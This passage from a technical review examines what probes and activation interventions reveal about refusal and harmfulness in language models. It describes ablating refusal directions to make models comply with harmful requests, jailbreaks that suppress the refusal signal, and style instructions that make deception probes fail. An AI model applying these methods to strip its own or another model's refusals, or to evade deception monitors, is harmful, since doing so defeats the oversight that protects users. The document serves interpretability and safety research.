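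The last few tokens can also be unrepresentative. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that, in several partially aligned reasoning models, a probe's refusal signal drops sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning, mainly because certain attention heads suppress it. This is consistent with the finding by Ri and colleagues that separation rises at the end, since a drop in the cases where the model complies would widen the gap. But a state CRAFT scores as safe could precede a change that leads to compliance.

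More fundamentally, the answer may not depend on this one activation. Attention lets the answer's tokens draw on every token of the reasoning, and the last token is only one of hundreds or thousands. If $h$ comes from the final layer, no attention head takes it as input, so it affects only the choice of the next token.

### The tests still to be done

Luo and colleagues report no interventions on the activations of the trained models. The most direct test would be an interchange intervention, swapping $h$ between safe and unsafe traces in both directions. Removing the direction that separates the regions would show whether the shaped variable is necessary for refusal, and pushing activations along the vector that $R_{\text{ls}}$ rewards would show whether it is sufficient.

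These tests would also need to cover earlier tokens, because other reasoning models settle on an outcome early. They would need to compare the CRAFT-trained model with the original model and with one trained on the textual reward alone. If the same swap changed refusals equally often in all three, the variable would be a mediator that CRAFT had not created.

Jailbreaks that target the latent score would test whether it still tracks the safety of the answer under attack. Luo and colleagues assume an attacker who can optimise prompts but can't alter the weights or the training data, and they acknowledge they have not validated CRAFT against fully adaptive attacks on its latent mechanism. If such an attack found even one prompt that keeps $z$ near the safe prototype while the model writes a harmful answer, it would prove that a safe latent score does not guarantee a safe answer.

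The CRAFT paper lists two other limitations. The method requires a lot of compute, and each model family needs its own training because hidden-state geometry differs too much between families for the prototypes and scorers to transfer. The second limitation qualifies the paper's description of the separation as model-independent, because two plots can look alike even when the underlying directions have nothing in common.

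## What probes and measures of separation show

Much of the evidence about safety and hidden states comes from probes and measures of separation, such as the pre-CRAFT distances that Luo and colleagues reported. This work has established that harmfulness is easy to decode from language models, but it is less clear what the probes detect.

### Harmfulness can be decoded at almost every depth

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, recorded the activations of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at the last token of each request, before the model responded. In every model family, a linear probe distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. Probes on single layers reached about 0.9 both early in the network and at its end. The best layer varied between models, so Goel and colleagues pooled the layers' scores and used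 the result to decide how closely a model should stay to its original behaviour during fine-tuning.

A label that probes can read at every layer is of little help in finding the mechanism of refusal. The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote, so a probe may find traces of the word "bomb" 20 layers later whether or not any component has used them. In the final layers, a probe may just be picking up the answer shortly before it appears, since a model about to refuse is often about to write "Sorry". The steps that lead from the request to the answer could happen anywhere in between.

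The labels also describe the requests, not what the models did with them. The harmful requests came mainly from collections that testers wrote to provoke bad behaviour, while the harmless ones came from sources such as Alpaca (general instructions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A probe could therefore do well on this comparison by distinguishing topics, such as crime and arithmetic.

### Controls that make a probe informative

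A high score may also reflect the probe more than the model. An activation contains thousands of numbers, and a typical safety probe learns from a few hundred prompts. When there are fewer prompts than numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. Accuracy on the prompts used for fitting is therefore meaningless, and accuracy on new prompts must still be compared with a baseline.

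Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure called selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They tested it with probes that label each word's part of speech using representations from ELMo, a small language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word.

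| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the large network could have got most of its score by memorising words. ELMo's layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

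*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but argues against using the control task as one. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The task therefore barely resembles language, and the best solution is simply to memorise each word's tag.

A more serious limitation is that a safety probe can be highly selective without detecting the property it is meant to detect. If every harmful prompt contains violent vocabulary, a probe that tracks the vocabulary will succeed on the real labels and fail on random ones. Testing with random labels measures how much a probe can memorise, but doesn't identify what it has found. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which is too generous when something else correlates with the label.

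Other controls address that question. A words-only baseline is a classifier given the prompt's text but not the model's activations. If it does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing. Matched prompts put the same alarming words in both classes. A shifted test set comes from different authors using a different method, so quirks of the first dataset no longer help. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple word counts did as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data (recounted in Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*).

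### Harmfulness probes on successor models

Tsatsos combined these controls to test whether a probe fitted to a base model still works on models derived from it. The study used four base models, with 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text generated by its larger model R1.

The training prompts came from XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording. For example, it contrasts "How can I kill a Python process?" with a question about killing a person. Each XSTest score was measured on prompt types left out of the probe's training. The shifted test set came from OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmful-sounding prompts that its moderation step classified as safe and 655 prompts that it classified as toxic.

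| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | False alarms on OR-Bench's safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best words-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | |

The probes clearly outperformed word-based classification on matched prompts. On OR-Bench, their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and at their default threshold they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts on the reasoning models. The probes therefore partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

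When Tsatsos kept the toxic prompts but replaced the safe ones that sounded alarming with ordinary Alpaca instructions, every probe had an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998. A probe can thus exceed 0.9 when the safe prompts are everyday requests but reach only 0.67 when they sound dangerous. This matters for the figures from Goel and colleagues, because an AUROC for harmfulness means little unless one knows what the harmless prompts were.

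On XSTest, applying the base model's probe unchanged to a successor changed the AUROC only slightly, by between −0.011 and +0.027. Yet the difference-in-means direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe detects only movement along its weight vector, so it misses rotation into other directions. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most of these rotated by similar amounts when DeepSeek's fine-tuning produced the reasoning models, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

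The most telling evidence about mechanism is that the probes work on base models, which have had no refusal training, although earlier work that Tsatsos cites found some refusal in them. Turning a base model into a chat model normally makes it refuse far more often, but the readout stayed almost the same after that change. If refusals did increase as expected, the decodable label cannot be what distinguishes a model that refuses from one that doesn't. The chat model could still use the label when it refuses. Tsatsos measured no refusals and ran no causal test, so the study cannot show whether it does.

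### Deception probes under changes of style and domain

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined probes for dishonest answers in Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. System prompts told each model to answer 1,000 factual questions either truthfully or falsely, and the probes used the activation at the last token of the answer. The probes for all four models reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. A words-only classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.56, close to chance, so by that standard the probes detected much more than vocabulary.

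However, the probes were responding to the state a model is in when it has been told to deceive, rather than to lies. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions. Kumar scored these failed lies separately for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models, and the probes detected them as well as real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000. The words-only baseline missed this because the instructions changed the activations but left little trace in the words.

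Next, Kumar told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 and 0.609 for the next two, and 0.485 for the largest, which is about chance. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more closely and so overwriting the cues the probes had learned.

When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the AUROC on the other four reached 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the collapse was entirely an artefact of narrow training data. The figures for the largest model don't fully support this, because the first experiment used layer 27 and the second used layer 34. On the same four styles, a probe trained without the added styles scored 0.485 in the first experiment and 0.921 in the second. Most of the recovery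 therefore came with the change of layer, and the added styles account for the last 0.06.

The drop in probe scores was more lasting when the kind of deception changed. Kumar had two other datasets, one of role-play with deceptive characters and one of answers that contradict the model's apparent beliefs. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on the dataset it was trained on. But in the largest model, the probe trained on false factual answers scored 0.147 on contradicted beliefs, so it usually rated the honest answer as more deceptive. The same transfer scored 0.753 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the new dataset did not improve scores on average. Each probe seems to have learned features specific to its own dataset, and those features can be associated with honest answers in another dataset.

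### The Alignment Quality Index

Some researchers treat separation itself as a measure of safety. The Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, presented at the conference EMNLP, scores a model by how well the activations for safe and unsafe text form distinct clusters. It combines two standard measures of cluster quality. Let there be $n_1$ safe and $n_2$ unsafe examples, $n$ in total. Let $D$ be the distance between the two cluster centres, and $W$ the sum of the squared distances from each point to its own centre. For two clusters, the Xie–Beni index (XBI) and the Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) are

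$$\mathrm{XBI} = \frac{W}{n D^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CHI} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n} \cdot \frac{D^2}{W} \cdot (n - 2),$$

and the score is

$$\mathrm{AQI} = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{\mathrm{XBI}} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \mathrm{CHI},$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ by default. Borah and colleagues describe the first term as capturing local compactness and the second as capturing global separation. With two clusters, though, both are multiples of $D^2/W$:

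$$\mathrm{CHI} = \frac{n_1 n_2 (n - 2)}{n^2} \cdot \frac{1}{\mathrm{XBI}}.$$

For 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples, CHI is exactly 249.5 times $1/\mathrm{XBI}$, so CHI supplies 99.6% of the score and $1/\mathrm{XBI}$ adds no information. The raw score also grows with the number of examples, and would be about ten times as high with 5,000 of each and the same geometry. Borah and colleagues rescale their published scores to run from 0 to 1, which may remove the dependence on sample size, but the two terms still measure the same thing.

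Two further choices make the classes easier to separate. The score uses a weighted average of the activations at all layers, and Borah and colleagues train the weights to push safe and unsafe examples apart while the model stays frozen. A high AQI therefore partly reflects a search for the layers where the classes differ most. The examples also differ in much more than safety. The safe prompts in their dataset, LITMUS, are general-knowledge questions, such as the year of the Battle of Hastings, and the unsafe ones come from collections of hateful, violent and criminal requests, so any model that represents topics should separate them.

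The evidence appears in the preprint, *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)* (2025), and concerns versions of Llama-2-Chat with 7 billion parameters. Across four conditions, AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.78, 0.65 and 0.40, and GPT-4's ratings of the outputs fell almost in step, from 0.82 to 0.75, 0.60 and 0.42. The last condition is the first model again, tested with hostile prompts, so the comparison covers only three models. Borah and colleagues rest their case for looking inside the model on situations where the two scores disagree:

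| Change | GPT-4 rating of outputs | AQI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request, then the same request with jailbreak wording | 0.32 to 0.81 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Before and after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations | 0.83 to 0.82 | 0.85 to 0.68 |
| Sampling temperature raised from 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.82 to 0.42 | 0.84 to 0.81 |

They interpret the first row as hidden misalignment that the output ratings miss. But a phrase such as "for educational use only" hardly changes a request's topic, so a score that mostly tracks topic would hardly change either. The second row could be a real early warning, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Confirming this would require evidence that the fine-tuned model later proved easier to misuse, which the comparison doesn't test.

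The last row is evidence against the index. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, made the outputs much worse according to GPT-4 but barely changed AQI. Borah and colleagues present this as robustness to sampling noise. But the noisy outputs are the behaviour users see, so a score of 0.81 is falsely reassuring when the model's answers rate 0.42.

*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation for why safe and harmful prompts separate in a model's representations after safety training. It argues that common alignment methods can be understood as estimating how far the distribution of preferred answers differs from that of rejected ones, and that this causes the separation. If this is right, the clusters are a by-product of training, and they can indicate that training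 took place even if they play no part in producing refusals.

Borah and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that clusters may come from vocabulary or topic, that scores for different models are not comparable, and that the index has no built-in way to attribute causes. They recommend combining it with activation patching. These concessions are hard to reconcile with their description of internal structure as the "true anchor of alignment fidelity". *DETONATE* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, uses a version of AQI built from two other cluster measures. It treats visibly separate clusters in a projection as validation of the index, which is circular because the index measures separation.

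### How plots, layers and tokens change the picture

A plot made with principal component analysis shows the two dimensions of greatest variance out of thousands, and these may not be the ones that carry the label. Kumar's deception probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the full activations, but between 0.61 and 0.80 with only the first principal component and between 0.82 and 0.96 with three. A two-dimensional plot of the same data could therefore show overlapping clouds even though a linear probe separates the classes almost perfectly.

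Kumar cites the weak result for one principal component as evidence that deception is not a single direction. This doesn't follow, because a linear probe on the full activations also scores each activation along a single direction, though not the direction of greatest variance. The failed transfers between datasets are better evidence for Kumar's claim.

Projections can also create separation. Suppose a researcher takes 200 vectors of pure random noise, each with 4,096 independent numbers, labels half of them "harmful" at random, and plots them along the difference between the two group means. The group means will differ by chance in every coordinate, and together these small differences put the two clouds about

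$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4096}{100}} \approx 9$$

standard deviations apart. New noise vectors plotted along the same line would show no separation. Real activations vary along fewer independent directions, so the effect would be smaller, but a plot whose axis comes from the labels needs points that played no part in choosing it.

Goel and colleagues use a different method, t-SNE, to plot harmful and harmless requests, which form distinct groups. This method is designed to keep near neighbours close together but distorts larger distances, so the width of the gap between groups can't be reliably interpreted. The paper's AUROC figures are much better evidence than the plot.

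Researchers can also get a more favourable result by choosing which layer to report. When Kumar resampled the data, the best layer ranged from layer 1 to layer 32 of 34 in the 4-billion-parameter model, and from layer 9 to layer 61 of 62 in the largest model. With ranges this wide, the location of the peak is almost no evidence of where a model computes anything. Tsatsos guarded against flattering choices by using only the training prompts to pick each layer. A figure that shows only the layer with the clearest clusters lacks this safeguard. The choice of token matters too. Ri and colleagues found clear separation at the start and end of a model's reasoning but much less in the middle.

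### What observation can settle

An account of a mechanism usually implies which activations should occur together, so observation can refute it without any intervention. Kumar tested the idea that deception probes merely detect entropy, meaning how uncertain the model is about its next word. If they did, the probe's score would closely follow entropy, and the probe would lose its accuracy once entropy was removed. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation never exceeded 0.454 in size, and removing the part of the signal that entropy explains lowered AUROC by at most 0.004, which refutes the idea.

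Observation can also show that having information a probe can read in a model's activations is not enough to produce a refusal. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) uses a small neural-network probe on the final layer as a guardrail that triggers refusals. The probe catches many malicious requests that had got past the model's own safety training, so the information was present in the activations even though the model did not refuse. Agreement between a probe's readout and behaviour is much weaker evidence for a link than this kind of disagreement is against one, because two models can give the same probe results and still behave differently.

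The guardrail is still useful, as is the detector Latent Guard, but such monitors need to be calibrated on data like the prompts they will screen. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A monitor's readings also stop being independent evidence if developers later train the model to satisfy the same probe.

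Probes can also help researchers decide where to intervene. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer. Patches from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the labels are shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat their controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they distinguish useful activations from useless ones at the same position. However, their training labels came from running the patches and recording which ones worked.

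## What changing the activations shows

A probe can detect harmfulness at almost every layer of a language model, but only an intervention can show whether what it detects causes the model to refuse. In the best-known interventions on refusal, Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the activations of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and added it to the activations in a second experiment.

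### Removing and adding the refusal direction

Removal, or ablation, tests whether refusal needs the direction. It subtracts the part of each activation $h$ that lies along the unit vector $\hat r$:

$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r.$$

Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, since a later layer could otherwise write the direction back into the residual stream. Addition tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusal. For this they took the difference between the two groups' means at its original length, $r$, and added it at a single layer:

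$$h' = h + r.$$

Removing the refusal direction from the models' activations mostly stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues also studied an optimised string of tokens that made the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model comply with harmful requests. The string lowered the activations' projection on the refusal direction, so the explanation that refusal depends on this direction held for at least one jailbreak that was not used to find it.

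Later work has reproduced the main result. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) ablated such a direction and measured how often the models refused harmful requests that had not been used to find it. The refusal rate fell from 95% to 12% in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and from 87% to 2% in Llama-3.1-8B. When they ablated a random direction instead, the rates were 94% and 89%.

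A direction can pass both tests without being the only one that controls refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two signals exceeds 1.5, and each signal is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. Removing either signal stops the refusals, and adding 2 to either one causes them. A researcher who found one signal would have no reason to look for the other.

### Cones and categories

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did look for others, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to search for vectors that suppress refusal when removed and induce it when added, with little effect on ordinary answers. They found whole cones of such vectors. A cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights:

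$$\mathcal{C} = \{\lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0,\ \text{not all zero}\}.$$

Any direction in the cone influences refusal, so the difference in means is one choice among many.

Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because later layers may compute one from the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, that ablating one direction must not change how strongly the activations align with the other at any layer. They found several directions that meet this condition and still affect refusal.

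According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), Joad and colleagues (2026) divided refusal into 11 categories by subject and extracted directions for them from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along any of these directions produced refusals about equally well, but the wording differed.

Khindkar and Povarova examined how Gemma-2-9B handles requests for harmful content and questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. The directions for the two categories were about 75° apart. When they removed the 250 sparse autoencoder features most closely tied to harmful content, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused every question about itself. Removing the features tied to questions about the model lowered refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful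 requests.

The second drop was mostly a change of wording. A language model used as a judge classified many of the former outright refusals as deflections, and only 10% of the answers as neither refusals nor deflections. Adding the harmful-content direction to questions about the model also changed the wording of its answers. It still refused, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. When Khindkar and Povarova switched on the harmful-content features during 50 harmless questions, the model refused eight of them, including one about learning Spanish, which it called a "potentially dangerous endeavor".

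The study used only 10 prompts per category to fit the directions and 10 to 20 to test most of the effects, so the percentages are rough. The separation between categories is still hard to explain if all refusals depend on one variable to the same degree.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it may track harm as well as refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. Activations at the last token of the request grouped mainly by whether it was harmful, but after the fixed text that closes the user's turn, at the last token before the answer, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

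To go beyond decoding and test for a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "certainly" or "no". "No" is a typical start to a refusal, but here it means that the request is harmless. Adding a direction to the activations should therefore favour "no" if it only makes the model more inclined to refuse, and "certainly" if it makes the model treat the request as harmful.

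Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests shifted the answers to "certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "no", although it made the model refuse when responding directly to the request. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal much more than the harmfulness signal.

This matters for representation shaping because developers usually label the training text as safe or unsafe. Training on those labels could make the harmfulness signal clearer without changing how later layers turn it into a refusal. The model would then represent a jailbreak as harmful and still comply with it.

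### Equal accuracy, unequal effect

Two directions can predict a behaviour equally well but differ greatly in how much they control it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied a different kind of refusal, in which a model responds that it doesn't know instead of inventing an answer. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which typically opens such refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

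Kazei fitted two probes at the end of the network, one before the model's final rescaling of the activations and one after it. The first distinguished refusals from wrong answers with 88.9% accuracy, and the second with 89.4%. Kazei then added each probe's direction to the activations for questions the model had answered wrongly. The first probe's direction changed the opening word to one typical of refusals in 41% of cases, and the second's did so in 92%, a difference no one could have predicted from the probes' accuracy.

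Sparse autoencoder features gave a similar result. One feature associated with apologies was active in 97% of refusals, but adding its direction never made the model open with an apology.

Kazei also checked what happened after the opening word. The table gives the results for 30 wrong answers as the push towards refusal grew.

| Length of the push, relative to the activation | Answers that open like a refusal | Answers that are refusals when read in full |
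|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

When the activations were pushed toward refusal, the model in most cases opened with refusal wording and then answered anyway. Forcing it to begin with the same words, without changing the activations, produced about the same share of full refusals. Pushing the activations the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers, while at least 93% of correct answers stayed correct. The direction therefore controls how the answer opens, and suppressing it doesn't bring out hidden knowledge. Researchers who score refusals by their first few words could easily mistake a change in the opening for a change in whether the model refuses.

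Kazei did not test whether this direction coincides with the one for refusing harmful requests. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied such refusals in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, using causal tests to choose which layer of Llama-3.2-3B to examine. They measured the separation between two groups with Cohen's d, the distance between the groups' means divided by the spread within the groups.

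| Layer | Separation (Cohen's d) | Harmful prompts still refused after removal | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.49 | 56% | 81% |
| 8 | 2.45 | 6% | 0% |
| 9 | 2.42 | 0% | 88% |
| 10 | 2.39 | 0% | 94% |

Layer 7 separates the groups best, but removing its direction still leaves more than half of the refusals. Habibi and colleagues chose layer 10, which passes both the separation and removal tests. They conclude that separation at layers such as 7 reflects a correlate of harmfulness and that the model's decision occurs at layer 10.

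The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. Each percentage comes from 16 prompts, so layers 9 and 10 differ by a single refusal. In the removal test, Habibi and colleagues subtracted 2.1 times the activation's projection on the direction, which leaves $-1.1$ times the original amount instead of zero. This reverses the signal instead of removing it, and a model might comply after a reversal even if it would still refuse without the signal. Addition had no effect at layer 8 but worked at the layers on either side, so the results probably depend on details of the intervention as well as on the layer.

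### Disclosures of suicidal thoughts

Refusal can be harmful when a person in distress seeks support from a model. Goel and colleagues asked whether models refuse such people through the same activation direction as they refuse harmful requests. They computed the direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any that mentioned suicide or self-harm, then tested it on social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

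The direction predicted which disclosures the models would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B. Goel and colleagues then ablated it on sets of posts containing every disclosure the model had refused and roughly as many it had answered. These are the results for posts from a Reddit support forum. An automated judge flagged a response as risky if, for example, it ignored the person's distress or gave inaccurate information.

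| Model | Direction removed | Refused | Response names the suicide risk | Response flagged as risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | None | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| | Random | 31.4% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| | Refusal | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| | Random | 30.9% | 74.5% | 46.4% |
| | Refusal | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |

The generic direction contributes to these refusals. In Phi-4-mini, explicit refusals almost vanished, and most of the refusals that remained were indirect, such as only referring the user elsewhere. But across three datasets and two models, the share of responses flagged as risky rose in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the other.

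Instructions written with clinicians worked far better. With them, Phi-4-mini refused 1.7% of the Reddit disclosures, and the judge flagged 2.9% of its responses. The instructions also lowered the activations' projection on the refusal direction. When Goel and colleagues added that component back, refusals rose to 10.5%, but flagged responses rose only to 3.7%. Most of the improvement in safety therefore did not depend on the refusal direction. A variable can mediate refusal without mediating safe behaviour in general, and a test that counts only refusals would not detect the difference.

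### Random directions of the same length

Any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its output. Researchers therefore repeat an intervention with random vectors of the same length as the chosen one. If the random vectors have the same effect, the size of the change may explain the result.

In Khindkar and Povarova's experiment on wording, the harmful-content direction produced 10.37 words about harm per 100 tokens, while random vectors of matched length produced 1.13 to 2.16, so the effect clearly depended on the direction. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues subtracted from the activations the amount by which the clinical instructions had lowered the projection on the refusal direction. Refusals fell from 35.3% to 15.2% in Phi-4-mini and from 34.0% to 14.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random shifts of the same size had no comparable effect in Phi-4-mini but lowered refusals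 about as much in Llama, so only the Phi-4-mini result is evidence that the direction mattered.

A random direction is a weaker control for ablation. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1.6%, of its length. Ablating that direction removes almost nothing, while ablating the refusal direction may remove much more. A fairer control would match the size of the change as well as the length of the vector. Researchers can also use a direction along which prompts vary for an unrelated reason, or the direction of a probe fitted to shuffled labels, which Kazei used alongside the random vectors.

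### Backup features

Ablation can also miss a real cause. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, removed sets of sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B until the models complied with harmful prompts. Many of these features had been inactive on those prompts, so removing them seemed unnecessary, since removing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing.

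However, when Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, far fewer refusals disappeared. The number of prompts that produced harmful answers fell from about 600 of 861 to 372 in the Llama model, and from about 280 to 103 in the Gemma model. Some silent features became active once the others were gone and restored the refusal, a process researchers call the hydra effect.

A shaped direction that normally produces refusals may therefore seem irrelevant when researchers remove it. They can find a backup by recording the other features during the ablation, because the backup should become more active once the shaped direction is gone. Removing both at once should then stop the refusals.

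A backup also limits what we can claim about the undisturbed model. The silent features in Prakash and colleagues' experiment cause refusal only in the damaged network. They contribute nothing on an ordinary run, though a jailbreak that suppresses the main route might activate them.

### Activations outside the normal range

Interventions can put a model into states that no prompt would produce. The size of the push is one reason, since many models rescale each activation before a component reads it. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation and $k$ times as long, the original part shrinks to

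$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k^2}}$$

of its former size after rescaling. That is 96% for $k = 0.3$ and 74% for $k = 0.9$, but only 16% for $k = 6$. Beyond that point, the experiment mostly shows what later layers do when they receive the added direction by itself.

Kazei's results show how much the size of the push matters. In Gemma 2 2B, a push towards refusal turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals, but the pushes in that run were 6 to 25 times the usual length of an activation. At 0.31 times the usual length, the push converted 30%, compared with 3% to 7% for two random directions, so the effect was real but much smaller than it first seemed. In Qwen3-1.7B, a push along one of three random directions turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers when it was 1.2 times as long as the activation. At 0.3 times, each random direction left at least 29 of the 30 refusals intact.

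Damaged output is also hard to score, because neither "safe" nor "compliant" describes incoherent text. Prakash and colleagues found that a safety classifier labelled degenerate text as safe, and a search for stock refusal phrases would count the same text as compliance.

In *MANCE*, Avitan and Goldberg (2026) propose keeping interventions near the activations that real inputs produce. They assume that these activations lie on a structured surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, estimate that surface from data, and project each change onto it. In 119 tests on text and images, with 13 language models, their best version removed non-linear traces of a concept better than earlier methods did. This supports their assumption, at least for removing concepts, but doesn't guarantee that an intervention uses the same pathway as the undisturbed model.

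### Patching through a dormant pathway

Activation patching can create an unnatural combination of activations when researchers patch only one direction, even though the replacement values come from a real run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can make an unused variable appear to cause a behaviour.

In a simple hypothetical case, a model's activation has three numbers, $(a, b, c)$, and the model refuses when $a + 1.5c > 0$. Harmful prompts give $(1, 1, 0)$ and harmless ones $(-1, -1, 0)$. The number $b$ has no effect on refusal, while $c$ can affect it but is dormant, meaning it is zero on every prompt. If a researcher patches the direction $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines $b$ and $c$, copying its value from a harmless prompt into a harmful one subtracts 1 from both numbers. This gives $(1, 0, -1)$, so $a + 1.5c = -0.5$ and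 the model complies with the harmful prompt. The reverse patch makes it refuse the harmless one.

The patch has used the difference in $b$ to change $c$. Patching either number by itself would leave the output unchanged, since $b$ doesn't affect the output and $c$ has the same value in both runs. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Patching one direction inside an MLP layer had a substantial effect, although patching the whole layer had almost none.

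Ablating the combined direction also exposes the problem in this example, because the harmful prompt becomes $(1, 0.5, -0.5)$ and the model still refuses. But suppose a shaping objective has widened $b$ to $\pm 3$. Ablation now gives $(1, 1.5, -1.5)$, and the model complies. Widening a variable the model doesn't use has made this second test, too, wrongly suggest that the variable matters. Testing harmless prompts would still raise suspicion, because the same ablation makes the model refuse them.

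In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the diagnosis. They showed that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

The reply makes a fair point about the definition. A real network may spread one variable over several components, some of which have no direct effect on the output, and a direction that includes them is not necessarily wrong. But it is still necessary to check whether the pathway a patch uses is active on ordinary prompts. A pathway that only the patch activates doesn't explain why the model ordinarily refuses, even if it reliably changes the output.

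### Concept Concentration and the limits of erasure

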